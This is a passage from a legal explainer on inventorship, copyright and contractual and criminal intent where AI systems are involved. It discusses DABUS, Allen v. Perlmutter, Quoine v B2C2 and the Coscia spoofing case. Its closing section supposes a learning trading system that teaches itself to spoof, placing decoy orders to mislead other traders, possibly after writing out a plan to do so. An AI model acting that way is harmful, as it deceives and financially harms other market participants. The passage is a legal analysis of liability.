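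An examiner can follow the 2025 guidance correctly and still grant a patent that a court later invalidates, because the guidance doesn't bind judges. The 2024 guidance it replaced also expressly lacked the force of law. No American court appears to have decided whether someone who relied on AI for a key idea conceived the invention, and in April 2026 the law firm Crowell & Moring was still discussing the question as a hypothetical.

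### Germany's answer

Germany's highest civil court took a different approach in Thaler's case about the food container. He offered several versions of the form. The first named DABUS as the inventor and listed Thaler only as a contact. If that was rejected, he asked to be allowed to name nobody. Another version named Thaler as the inventor but added a sentence to the patent's description saying that DABUS had created the invention. The last named Thaler as the inventor who had prompted DABUS to generate the invention.

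In *DABUS* (2024), Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed only the last of Thaler's requests, which named him as the inventor and said he had prompted DABUS to create the invention. The court held that an inventor must be human and that the applicant must name one. In an earlier request, a sentence about DABUS in the description cast doubt on whether Thaler was claiming to be the inventor. The wording about prompting made clear that DABUS was just the means he had used.

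Under the court's test, a person who uses AI is an inventor if their contribution significantly influenced the overall success, even if the contribution was not inventive in itself. The judges excluded only contributions that made no real difference to the solution and work that someone did on another person's instructions. An applicant can therefore name a human inventor even if they believe the AI made the main contribution. The judges saw no risk of an invention without an inventor because, as far as scientists knew, no system searched for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence.

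An American judge looks for the complete idea in a person's mind, while a German judge looks for a person's influence on the result, which is much easier to find. But the German court did not decide how much influence is needed. It left open whether various contributions would be enough, including making or owning the system, programming or training it, starting the search, and choosing among the results. The court's belief that a human being is always involved will also help less as people do less, because someone will still have to start the system, but that may not be enough.

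The court also did not find that Thaler had actually invented the container. The German patent office doesn't normally check whether the right person has been named, and anyone who claims to be the true inventor has to bring separate proceedings. The judges left open whether relying on AI could make an invention fail the "inventive step" requirement, which is that it not be obvious to a specialist. A person might therefore count as the inventor in Germany and still not get a patent.

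### Three prompts for one drug

Suppose Ines, a pharmacologist, wants a drug for a rare kidney disease and uses an AI system that designs molecules. The system gives her the structure of one new molecule and a method of making it. Her lab makes it, it works without any changes, and she applies for a patent on the molecule. She might have typed any of these prompts:

- **A goal:** "Find a treatment for this disease."
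- **A target:** "Design a pill that blocks protein K but not the similar protein L." Ines had worked out for herself that K drives the disease.
- **A search specification:** Ines gives the structure of an existing compound, marks the one position she wants to change, and lists twelve chemical groups that she knows how to attach there. She asks which of the twelve resulting molecules will block K best.

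| Prompt | Conception alone (US, 2025) | Significant contribution (US, 2024) | Influence on the result (Germany) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal | Nobody, unless understanding the answer is enough | Probably nobody | Ines, if starting the search is enough |
| A target | Probably nobody | Possibly Ines | Probably Ines |
| A search specification | Probably Ines | Ines | Ines |

With the first prompt, Ines has only a goal. Her lab's successful test might have helped her in some situations under the 2024 guidance, but here it only confirmed that a finished molecule worked.

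The second prompt contains real science, and without it the system might have gone after the wrong protein. It influenced the result and could have counted as a significant contribution in 2024. But Ines did not know the structure of the molecule, and the scientists in Amgen lost for the same reason. She might do better to claim a method of treating the disease by blocking K, which was her idea. She would then have to teach other specialists in the patent how to do that across the whole range of the claim, and one molecule may not be enough.

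With the third prompt, Ines had twelve definite molecules in mind before the software ran, and she knew how to make each of them. She didn't know which would work best, but Burroughs Wellcome didn't know that AZT would work when it sent the sample to Broder. The software did roughly what Broder's test did. The comparison is imperfect because the company had settled on one drug in its draft application, while Ines still had twelve. The comparison would fail if she had listed ten million computer-generated structures, since a list like that is closer to a research plan than to a settled idea.

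The system's developer is not an inventor in any of these versions, for the same reason that Lauren wasn't. A colleague of Ines who had trained the system specifically to block K might have been an inventor under the 2024 guidance.

If the first molecule had turned out to be toxic, and Ines had worked out which part of its structure to change and how, she would probably be the inventor of the altered molecule, as Marisa and Naz were of theirs. This would probably be true even if she had used the vaguest of the three prompts.

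## How much must a person contribute to count as the author?

Ines can patent a molecule if she had it fully in mind before the software ran. A complete idea isn't enough to get the copyright in a picture, because copyright protects only the expression of an idea, meaning the particular words, lines, colors or sounds used to convey it. For example, anyone may paint a cat reading a newspaper, as long as they don't copy another artist's painting of one. Judges therefore look for whoever made the choices that show in the finished work. Under a rule older than computers, a person can be the author of a picture that a machine produced if they made enough of those choices.

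### Oscar Wilde's portrait

In 1882 the photographer Napoleon Sarony made a portrait of Oscar Wilde, and the Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company printed some 85,000 copies without permission. The company argued that a photograph has no author because a camera mechanically records whatever is in front of it. In Burrow-Giles v. Sarony (1884), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Sarony because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and drawn out Wilde's expression. The justices treated an author as the person "to whom anything owes its origin", and the picture owed its origin to those decisions. The law professor Christine Haight Farley has since argued that Sarony left assistants to operate the camera and do some of the staging, a possibility the Court didn't consider.

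The justices also left open whether an ordinary photograph, with no staging, had an author. Later courts made this easy to answer by requiring very little creativity. In Feist v. Rural (1991), a dispute over a telephone directory, the Supreme Court said that even a slight amount is enough, although an alphabetical list of subscribers did not have it. By that standard, a tourist's snapshot qualifies. But the Court also said that copyright covers only the parts of a work that originate with the author. This causes trouble for people who use image generators, because their pictures are often creative enough but it is disputed who supplied the creativity.

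### What the Copyright Office will register

An American work has copyright from the moment someone makes it, but the owner normally has to apply for registration before suing a copier. The U.S. Copyright Office is therefore usually the first to decide whether a person contributed enough to count as the author. In its fullest explanation, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), the Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone "do not provide sufficient human control" to make the user an author.

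To show how much a prompt leaves to the software, US Copyright Office staff used one for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The software filled in everything else, including the cat's size, pose and expression and the clothes under the robe, and it gave the cat a human hand, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*.

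The Office thinks rewriting a prompt many times doesn't help a user claim authorship. It compared this to "re-rolling" dice, since the user gets more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them. The hours spent don't count either, because Feist also established that hard work alone isn't enough for copyright. One objection, in a National Law Review commentary, is that many artists work in much this way, by keeping the accidents they like.

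A user can still own part of the result. Suppose Ana, the café owner, wants a pattern of birds for her cups. If she draws the birds by hand and has the software color them, she owns whatever part of her drawing remains visible. If she arranges a dozen generated birds around the cup, she can own the layout, and if she repaints their wings, she can own those changes. Competitors could still copy whatever the software supplied.

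Kristina Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* shows how narrow such a right can be. The Office registered it in 2022, then learned that Kashtanova had made the pictures with Midjourney, an image generator, using "hundreds or thousands" of prompts. In February 2023 it replaced the registration with one that covered the text and the way Kashtanova had selected and arranged the pictures and words on each page, but not the pictures themselves. Reprinting the comic would infringe that copyright, but putting a single panel on a T-shirt without the words probably wouldn't.

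Kent Keirsey, the head of the software company Invoke, succeeded in registering a picture called *A Single Piece of American Cheese* in January 2025. He generated an image, then marked regions of it for the software to fill in again, about 35 times in all. The Copyright Office first refused the application, but accepted it after seeing a time-lapse video of the work. The registration covers the selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated material.

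The two decisions are harder to reconcile than they look, because each of Keirsey's edits was a prompt followed by a choice among outputs, which the Office says is not authorship. But Keirsey could decide where each thing went in a picture without changing the rest, which Kashtanova mostly could not do.

### Six hundred and twenty-four prompts

Jason Allen's lawsuit, Allen v. Perlmutter, will test the Copyright Office's position in court. Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022.

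Allen (2024), in *Plaintiff’s Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial*, described how he made an image with Midjourney. He imagined women in Victorian dresses and space helmets performing an opera. Midjourney returned four images for each prompt. He studied which words the images reflected, rewrote the prompt and tried again, at least 624 times. He estimated that generating and reviewing the images took 114 hours, not counting the time he spent writing. He then retouched one image in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software.

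Allen's application to the Copyright Office didn't mention AI. The examiner knew from news coverage that he had used it and asked for the prompts. Allen would describe them only in general terms, because he thought revealing them would be like explaining a magic trick. The Office offered to consider registering his own additions if he gave up any claim to the image Midjourney had generated. He declined, and after the third refusal he sued in September 2024. He complained that in the meantime a seller on Etsy was offering copies, and an Australian artist had put the whole image into another work, remarking that nothing had been stolen because Allen had never owned it.

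Allen compares himself to a film director, with Midjourney as a cameraman who needs repeated instructions. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) describes his August 2025 motion, which relies heavily on Sarony and Feist. He argues that Sarony also used a machine, and that 624 rounds of decisions easily exceed the slight creativity that Feist requires. He accuses the Office of policing artists' methods, which the Copyright Act doesn't restrict. He also says the Office's own account of how his prompts set the genre, tone, colors and style proves his case.

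Allen's comparison of himself to a director hurts his case more than it helps. He adds that a director whose cameraman failed as often as Midjourney did would hire another one, which suggests that the software wasn't doing what he told it to.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that Allen is like a collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one, but doesn't become the painter. In an earlier software case, S.O.S. v. Payday, a woman who told programmers what their program should do was not its author because she had written none of the code.

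The lawyers also quoted Midjourney's warning to users that anything left out of a prompt would be "randomized" and that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. One prompt in the record, for a happy white bunny with low ears, produced several bunnies with high ears and at least one that looked miserable. On this evidence, the number of attempts, 624, shows that each one gave little control over the image.

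Allen's refusal to hand over his prompts seriously weakens his case. As in Thaler's case, the judge will normally consider only the material the Office had, which here was a list of categories such as "tone" and "composition". Allen may have written a prompt that fixed the position of every figure on the stage, but the court has no way to know.

The two sides also disagree about how freely the judge may review the Office's decision. Allen relies on the 2024 ruling that ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The Office replies that it applied a settled standard to particular facts, and that judges should overturn such a decision only if it is unreasonable. The Office also says that even if Allen wins, the court can only send the application back to be reconsidered.

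McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026 (*Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection*). The case was still pending on May 28, when Faegre Drinker published *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and no decision appears to have followed by early December. For now, the rule that prompts aren't enough is the Office's reading of the law, and no court has endorsed it. An applicant whom the Office has turned down can still sue someone who copies the work, and the judge in that suit would decide whether the work has an author. Allen could try this against the seller on Etsy.

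### Courts outside the United States

In Li v. Liu, decided in November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court held that copyright protected a picture made with an AI image generator. Li had used Stable Diffusion to make a portrait of a young woman and posted it online. Liu, a blogger, used it to illustrate a poem after someone had removed Li's watermark. The judges found that Li had made an intellectual contribution by choosing the prompts and their order, setting the technical parameters, and adjusting both after seeing the first results. Li had specified details such as the hairstyle, the type of film and the golden light of early evening. The judges regarded Stable Diffusion as a tool and held that its developers were not the authors because they had made only the tool. The court ordered Liu to apologize and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

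American officials would classify most of Li's prompts as ideas. The Beijing judges saw them as aesthetic decisions like a photographer's, a comparison that is easier to accept because the prompts included film stock and lighting. The judges also wanted to encourage people to create with new tools, a goal the Copyright Office gives less weight.

European Union law requires a work to be the author's own intellectual creation. In the Painer case (2011), about a school photographer's portraits, the EU's highest court said that a photographer can meet this test through free choices about pose, lighting, framing and atmosphere, a list close to the one in Sarony. In February 2026, a local court in Munich applied the EU test to three AI-generated logos and refused them copyright protection. The judge accepted that prompting could in principle be creative enough, but found that the design choices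 had come from the software.

Britain has an unusual rule for works that a computer generates without a human author. Under a 1988 statute, the author is whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work", and protection lasts 50 years. The best-known ruling on it, Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games (2006), concerned a video game of pool. The court held that the programmer who had devised the game's images and rules was the author of what appeared on the screen, and that the player was not, because playing pool isn't an artistic contribution.

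That reasoning might favor the developer of an image generator over its users. But a user who types a description of a picture contributes something more artistic than a pool shot, and the developer of a general-purpose model has no particular picture in mind. The British government has consulted on abolishing the rule.

### Accidents and control

Allen's argument about luck deserves more attention than his argument about effort. Photographers and painters keep results they never planned, and a landscape photographer doesn't decide where each leaf goes. In Alfred Bell v. Catalda (1951), a federal appeals court said that if a clap of thunder made an engraver's hand slip, the engraver could adopt the accident and own it. Allen wants to adopt what Midjourney produced in the same way.

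The government's lawyers reply that the slip was still the engraver's own, while Allen wants to adopt work made by someone or something else. They point out that he has conceded that picking up a shell on the beach may not make it yours. On painters, the U.S. Copyright Office says that it asks for control, which is different from being able to predict the result. Jackson Pollock couldn't predict where each drop of paint would land, but he chose the colors, the number of layers and where to make each addition, and he applied the paint with his own movements.

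One way to apply this distinction is to imagine making the work again with all of the person's decisions unchanged and see what changes. If Sarony had exposed a second plate with the same pose, costume and light, he would have got almost the same portrait. If Pollock had repeated every movement, individual drips would have fallen differently, but the colors, density and broad pattern would have remained, and those are much of what people recognize in the painting. In the record of Allen's case, a prompt for a "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eyes. They shared only the idea of a green ceramic owl, which anyone may use.

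Under this test, a careless snapshot has a stronger claim to authorship than the image Allen made with 114 hours of prompting. A tourist who photographs a fountain with a phone chooses the viewpoint, the framing and the moment, and those choices determine almost everything in the picture. Copyright does not depend on how long someone worked, though that may seem unfair to Allen.

The test also shows that the Office went too far when its lawyers argued that Allen's secret prompt, however detailed, must have left major elements to chance. A sufficiently long and precise description could leave less to chance than a street photographer does, at least with software that follows it. Midjourney followed prompts poorly in 2022, so the argument may be right about Allen's picture but wrong about one made today.

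Repeatability isn't enough either. Many image generators let the user fix the random starting number, so that the same prompt and settings produce the same picture. The user still can't choose the pose this way, because nobody can tell what a number will produce until the picture appears. Sarony knew roughly what turning Wilde toward the light would do before he did it. When judges and officials talk about control, they seem to mean partly that a person has some idea of what a choice will change.

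Allen also had to accept or reject each image as a whole. The Office's lawyers stressed in a footnote that his case doesn't concern newer models, released from early 2025, which let people edit an image by describing the change in plain English. Someone who tells such a model to lengthen a sleeve, move a lamp and darken the sky, and gets exactly that, is doing much the same thing as Keirsey did with regions. It would be odd to protect someone who marks the sleeve with a mouse but not someone who names it. A ruling against Allen would leave open whether such edits count as authorship, a question that now affects far more people than the one about Midjourney's second version.

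### Proving what the human did

All of these tests depend on facts that usually only the applicant knows. In the United States, the Office relies on applicants to disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial. A brief description is enough, and the Office doesn't ask for a list of tools or percentages. By January 2025 it had registered hundreds of works containing such material, and a year later its lawyers put the number in the thousands.

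Nobody knows how many applicants don't disclose that they used AI. The Office found out about Allen because he had won a prize. The incentive to keep quiet resembles the one in British patent law, and it is stronger in one way, because courts presume that a copyright is valid if it was registered within five years of publication. An accused copier then has to produce evidence against it. But if the copier shows that the owner knowingly left out something that would have led the Office to refuse registration, a court can disregard the registration, and the owner may lose the lawsuit.

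Chinese courts put the burden of proof on the person claiming copyright, and they have become stricter since Li v. Liu. In that case, Li could show the judges how the picture was made by rerunning the software with the same prompts and settings. In a later case, a designer named Feng had used Midjourney to make pictures of a translucent, butterfly-shaped children's chair and sued a company that sold similar chairs. A court in Zhangjiagang rejected the claim in 2025 because Feng had no original records of the process and couldn't reproduce the pictures, and the judges found no proof of individual choices beyond a short description.

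Around the same time, a court in nearby Changshu protected a picture of a heart-shaped balloon. The picture's creator could show how they had changed the prompts and what they had then altered in Photoshop. The Beijing Internet Court turned down a claimant who had only re-enacted the process after the dispute began, because it wanted records from the time of creation.

A Czech claimant with an even weaker case had asked the image generator DALL-E for a picture of two parties signing a contract, showing only their hands, and a law firm copied it onto its website. In October 2023 the Municipal Court in Prague dismissed his claim because he had only his own word as evidence that the picture came from his prompt. The judges added that a picture made by AI was not the creative work of a natural person, and that the prompt was at most an idea. The decision is often cited as Europe's first ruling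 on AI authorship, but it is a poor test of the law because the claim failed for lack of evidence.

Companies have started to prepare for these disputes. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* describes businesses that let AI write much of their software and now document what their engineers contribute, while relying more on trade secrets. Secrecy can work for source code, but illustrators can't rely on it because they have to show people their work.

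The most useful records depend on where the owner expects to sue. A log of prompts and settings could win a case in Beijing. In the United States, the same log might only prove that the user made 624 attempts and left the results to chance. Successive versions of the file would be more useful there, because they show what a person moved, redrew or painted over. For the birds on Ana's cups, the best evidence would be her pencil drawing.

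## Whose intention counts when algorithms trade?

Software makes many deals in milliseconds while nobody is watching, and the company that runs it normally has to honor them. But some legal rules depend on what a party knew or intended, so a judge has to decide whose state of mind counts. The leading decision comes from Singapore, in a case where a cryptocurrency exchange forgot to update one of its programs.

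### Ten bitcoins for one ether

Quoine ran an online exchange where customers traded cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It was also the exchange's main market maker, continually offering both to buy and to sell so that other customers could always find someone to trade with. Its program, the Quoter, placed these orders using prices from other exchanges. B2C2, an English company, also made markets there, using software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost entirely by himself.

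Boonen's software worked out its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. It couldn't run if there were no usable orders, so Boonen gave it a fallback price. For selling ether, he first tried a very high number, then 50 bitcoins, and settled on 10 bitcoins for each ether.

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) gives this sequence of events:

1. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed the login passwords for several critical systems but overlooked the Quoter. The Quoter could no longer read other exchanges' prices and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin.
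2. Over the next six days the existing orders ran down, until few were left.
3. Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a trader named Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software valued their positions at the prices then on offer, so the shortage of orders made it look as if they might not be able to repay. On April 19 the software automatically bought ether on their behalf, at the best available price.
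4. Pulsar's purchases used up the cheapest offers, then more expensive ones, and finally reached B2C2's fallback price. Tomita's trades ended up there too, by a slightly different route.

In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoins. The buyers paid roughly 250 times the market rate, which was around 0.04 bitcoin per ether. One buyer had only about 13.5 bitcoins in the account, according to the Singapore International Commercial Court's trial decision in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019).

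At 6:15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine's support team about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine canceled the trades that day and took the bitcoins back, and B2C2 sued. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine had posted a warning on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but it hadn't given customers enough notice for the warning to become part of the contract. Quoine also couldn't rely on the fact that other exchanges canceled such trades, because those exchanges had reserved the right to do so in their contracts. Quoine therefore argued that the trades themselves were invalid.

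### Who has to know about a mistake

Someone who makes a bad bargain normally has to keep it. Unilateral mistake is an exception that applies when one side is wrong about a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other side knows it. In an earlier Singapore case, buyers rushed to order laser printers that a website listed at 66 Singapore dollars instead of 3,854. They couldn't enforce the sale because they had realized the price was an error.

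Singapore has two versions of the rule. Under the common law, the contract is void, as if it had never existed, if the other side actually knew about the mistake. Under equity, a more flexible body of rules that judges developed to prevent unfair results, a court can set the contract aside even if the other side only ought to have known, provided that side also behaved unconscionably. An honest seller who has no reason to suspect an error is safe under both. Ana would probably fail if she relied on these rules to escape the order for porcelain cups, because forty boxes look like an ordinary purchase to a wholesaler.

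On the night of April 19, no person on either side knew that the contracts existed or that anything had gone wrong. Taken literally, the rule could never help anyone who made a mistake when trading against a machine. Two academics, Low and Mik, pointed out that this would make companies that traded by algorithm completely immune from the doctrine.

### The programmer's state of mind

The trial judge, Simon Thorley, contrasted trading software with a kitchen blender. Whoever puts in the ingredients and switches the blender on knows what it is doing, so that person's intention counts. With trading software, the programmer determines how it will respond to the market, not the person who switches it on, so Thorley looked at what Boonen knew when he wrote the program. Quoine had asked Thorley to imagine the traders meeting on the floor of an exchange and to consider what they would have agreed.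 He refused because both sides had chosen to trade without people.

The Court of Appeal agreed by four votes to one. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon extended the relevant period, so that it ran from the writing of the program until the contract was made. Otherwise a programmer who later found out that other traders were making errors could leave the software running and keep the profits. The majority asked whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that.

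On the trial judge's findings, Boonen was doing neither. He had set the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if a trade went through in a strange market. He thought such a trade unlikely, hadn't considered customers with loans, and didn't know that the Quoter had failed. The majority gave his email little weight because he wrote it after the trades. If anything, it suggested that he hadn't planned to exploit a breakdown.

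The majority had another reason for ruling against Quoine. Pulsar and Tomita had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but they were not mistaken about a term of the contracts, since Quoine's software had offered on their behalf to pay the best available price and had done so. In Smith v. Hughes, an English case from 1871, a racehorse trainer wrongly thought that the oats he was buying were old. He could escape the contract only if the seller knew he thought it promised old oats, and it was not enough that the seller had noticed his mistake about the oats themselves. This reasoning was enough to defeat Quoine's common-law argument, so the rule about the programmer's knowledge was partly a fallback. The judges nevertheless set out that rule at length as the method for future cases.

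B2C2 won damages but did not get the bitcoins back. Their price had risen so much by the trial that Thorley thought handing them over would be too harsh on Quoine.

### What a trader would have seen the next morning

Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge who sat on the appeal, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He asked whether any reasonable trader who learned what had happened could have thought it was anything but a serious error. Boonen was connected to 15 exchanges and could see that nothing unusual had happened in the wider market. He described the event as a breakdown in an email that the trial judge hadn't mentioned.

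Mance thought the majority's test was almost impossible to satisfy. Boonen couldn't have foreseen this failure, so Quoine had to show that every sale at 10 bitcoins, in any imaginable market, would be a mistake. Boonen only had to answer that markets sometimes do unfathomable things. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that traders who use them shouldn't have to accept every result of an obvious malfunction. He also didn't think Quoine's carelessness should decide the case, because a mouse could have caused the same failure by eating through a cable. He would have granted relief under equity because a court could then refuse relief if B2C2's software had already sold the bitcoins to an innocent buyer.

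The majority answered that the parties had agreed to trade without a last look at the price, and that a judge shouldn't add one afterwards. This argument is strong when both sides are professional firms, particularly since other exchanges had written cancellation clauses. It is weaker against Pulsar and Tomita, who hadn't written Quoine's terms. Mance's test is easy to apply to a price 250 times too high, but traders would have to guess how a judge would treat one that was three times too high.

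### A price that nobody chose

The majority's rule applies to deterministic programs, which the judges defined as programs that always produce the same output from the same input. They added that such a program does only what the programmer has told it to do. Ordinary software usually has both properties, but a program can have one without the other. A neural network can give the same answer to the same input every time even though no person chose any of its answers. A program that adds a small random amount to each price is not deterministic, but its programmer knows exactly what it does and why.

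The judges' reasoning depends on the programmer having decided the response. They could trace the price of 10 bitcoins back to the man who had typed it in.

Suppose B2C2 had instead used a system that learned to set prices from years of trading records, with profit as its only goal. In those records, customers whose positions an exchange was closing automatically had paid almost any price when few offers were left, so on April 19 the system offers ether at 10 bitcoins. Nobody at B2C2 picked that number or thought about customers with loans. Under the majority's test, B2C2 would win more easily than it actually did, because it wouldn't have to explain why Boonen had chosen 10.

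If Boonen had written a rule telling the software to charge 250 times the market price whenever another exchange user's system broke down, B2C2 would probably have lost. He would have known that the buyers were making a mistake and would have been trying to profit from it. The learning system could earn the same money without anyone at the company knowing, which brings back the immunity that Low and Mik worried about.

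The majority's rule leaves some room to avoid this result, because it covers what "the person running the algorithm" learned before the contract as well as what the programmer knew. If B2C2's tests or logs had shown that the system overcharged buyers after breakdowns, and the company had kept using it, a judge could find the necessary knowledge. A judge could also consider what the company ought to have found out by testing, but in Singapore that would be enough only if its conduct had also been unconscionable, and testing very little might be merely careless.

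In SCL's *Explainable machine learning* (2020), the solicitor Tom Whittaker explains why asking the programmers may not help. A learning system may have many programmers, its users may also have shaped it, and the tools for explaining its decisions give only a simplified account. He notes that under Mance's approach a court can decide from outside events, without examining the software. For errors this large, Mance's test suits learning systems better, because the answer is the same whether a person or a training process produced the price.

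Thorley limited his ruling to deterministic programs and expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that might "be said to have a mind of its own". In a 2018 patent case, the UK Supreme Court was confident that judges who could identify the governing mind of a corporation could do the same for robots. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because a corporation's governing mind is that of a human being, usually a senior manager.

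### The fund that traded without people

Tyndaris v. VWM, an English lawsuit over a learning system, involved a different kind of loss. VWM, the investment company of the Hong Kong businessman Samathur Li, wanted a fund that would trade without human intervention, to remove emotion and bias. In 2017 it hired Tyndaris, an investment manager based in Monaco. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), which draws on the parties' court filings, Tyndaris was to trade on signals from an AI system called K1, which searched news and social media to gauge the market's mood.

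K1 started trading in December 2017. On February 14, 2018, it predicted a rise in American shares, and the fund bought $1.5 billion of futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Inflation figures came out higher than expected and the market fell. The fund had a "stop loss", an instruction to sell automatically once a loss reached 1.4 percent, so it sold and lost $20.5 million. The market recovered within hours.

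VWM stopped the trading. Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed for its losses, saying that Tyndaris had misled it about K1's abilities. Financial Advisor's *Who to Take to Court When a Robot Loses Your Fortune* reports that Li and Raffaele Costa, the head of Tyndaris, disagree about who was supposed to set the stop loss. Li claimed Costa had promised that K1 would work out a suitable level each day, while Costa claimed he had told Li that people would set it. Daniel Mattes, whose company developed K1, said it was never designed to make that decision.

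The High Court was due to hear the case in mid-2020, but the dispute appears to have ended without a judgment on who was responsible for the loss. VWM's claim depended on what Costa had said when selling the service and whether Tyndaris had tested K1 properly, so neither side needed to know what K1 had "intended" on Valentine's Day. Lawyers at Simmons & Simmons expected a defendant to argue eventually that an AI system's independent decision had broken the chain of causation, but they doubted that "the computer did it" would impress a court soon.

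### Orders that a trader never wants filled

A client can base a claim on what a salesperson promised, but a prosecutor in an American spoofing case must prove intent. Congress made spoofing a crime in 2010, defining it as placing an order on a futures exchange while intending to cancel it before anyone accepts it.

Suppose corn costs $3.05 a bushel and a trader wants to buy at $3.00. The trader places a small order to buy at that price, then very large orders to sell at $3.04, $3.03 and so on. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling and lower their prices. When someone fills the small order, the trader cancels the large ones. The same trick in reverse lets the trader sell the corn at a higher price.

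Michael Coscia, the first person an American jury convicted of spoofing, used a computer to do it for about ten weeks in 2011. In one round he sold five copper contracts and bought five back at a slightly lower price in about two-thirds of a second. He repeated the process tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million. He was sentenced to three years in prison, and the Seventh Circuit federal appeals court upheld his conviction in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017).

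Coscia's defense was that his orders were real because anyone could have accepted them. His lawyers added that high-speed traders cancel 98 percent of their orders, so nothing separated his intentions from everyone else's. The prosecutors answered with the design of his software. Jeremiah Park, the programmer Coscia had hired, testified that Coscia wanted it to work "[l]ike a decoy". It canceled the large orders in any of these situations:

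- a short time had passed, usually measured in milliseconds
- another trader had started to fill a large order
- other traders had completely filled the small order

Together these conditions left almost no way for a large order to be filled. The judges contrasted the large orders with ordinary orders that a trader cancels only if something happens later, such as a fall in the price. The trading records matched the design, with other traders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange filling about 36 percent of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08 percent of the large ones.

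When regulators asked Coscia why only the large orders had these protections, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." This was a poor answer because he had commissioned the program. He could not have formed a separate intention about each of more than 450,000 large orders, and the judges didn't expect him to. They inferred a single intention to cancel all of them from the instructions he had given Park and from the results.

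Boonen was both B2C2's programmer and one of its directors, so the Singapore judges never had to choose between the programmer's intention and the company's. In the American case, Park wrote the program for Coscia, and the court looked to Coscia's own intention, with Park's knowledge as evidence of it. This approach is better when a company buys its software, because an outside programmer may know very little about how the customer plans to trade.

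### The programmer on trial

Prosecutors didn't charge Park, but they charged another programmer, Jitesh Thakkar. His company, Edge Financial Technologies, had written software for Navinder Sarao, a London trader. American authorities blamed Sarao for contributing to the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar*, a grand jury indicted Thakkar in February 2018 on one count of conspiracy and two of spoofing.

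The software had a "Back-of-Book" function. It kept Sarao's orders behind everyone else's at the same price, so that other traders would rarely reach them, and canceled an order as soon as anyone filled part of it. This resembles Coscia's program, but Thakkar hadn't placed any orders, so the prosecutors had to show that he knew what Sarao would do with the function and meant to help.

The prosecution failed, as Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) reports. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy mid-trial because there was no evidence of an agreement with Sarao. The jury split ten to two in his favor on the spoofing counts, and the government dropped the case in April 2019. Thakkar's lawyers had argued that he never met Sarao in person and that Sarao had told him only that he wanted to keep his orders at the back of the queue. According to Perkins Coie, they also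 stressed that Thakkar and his company earned about $24,000 for the software and received none of the millions Sarao made.

The program's design, which was strong evidence against Coscia, was therefore much weaker evidence against a programmer. Asking for orders that avoid being filled raises questions about a trader's intent, but a contractor can plausibly say that he only built a feature the customer requested. The outcome doesn't establish that programmers are safe from conviction. Two jurors thought Thakkar was guilty, and a message from Sarao describing the plan might have persuaded the others.

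The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, had also sued Thakkar and Edge. In August 2020 it agreed to drop its claims against Thakkar (Rosen, 2020), while Edge accepted a court order that required it to pay $72,600 and barred it from programming for these markets for two years. The CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement* (2020) describes Edge as having known that Sarao, whom it calls "Trader A", planned to spoof. A company can know something only through the people who work for it, but the order does not identify which of them knew. Because Edge agreed to the order, no judge had to decide this after hearing both sides.

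### A system that learns to spoof

Coscia told Park what he wanted. A company could instead give a learning system access to a futures exchange and tell it only to make money. If placing large orders and quickly canceling them moved prices in its favor, training could reinforce that pattern without anyone asking for it.

A prosecutor would still have the trading records, which might look just like Coscia's. But there would be no programmer to testify about a decoy, and perhaps no written rule about when to cancel. Coscia was being evasive when he said "That's just how it was programmed," but if the head of this company said the system had learned to trade that way, it might be true. Some systems built on language models write out their reasoning before they act. A written plan to mislead other traders would be good evidence of what the system was doing, but the statute punishes a person's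 intention. Whether an AI agent's own "intent" could ever count also comes up under computer-access law.

The company's position would change once someone noticed the trading pattern. Exchanges monitor trading, and a compliance officer at another exchange testified that Coscia's pattern of cancellations was highly unusual. If an exchange warned the company and the company left the system running, prosecutors could argue that every later order was part of a scheme the company knew about and wanted to continue. Chief Justice Menon's reason for looking beyond the moment of programming applies here too. Prosecutors would find it much harder to pursue the profits from before the warning with a spoofing charge.

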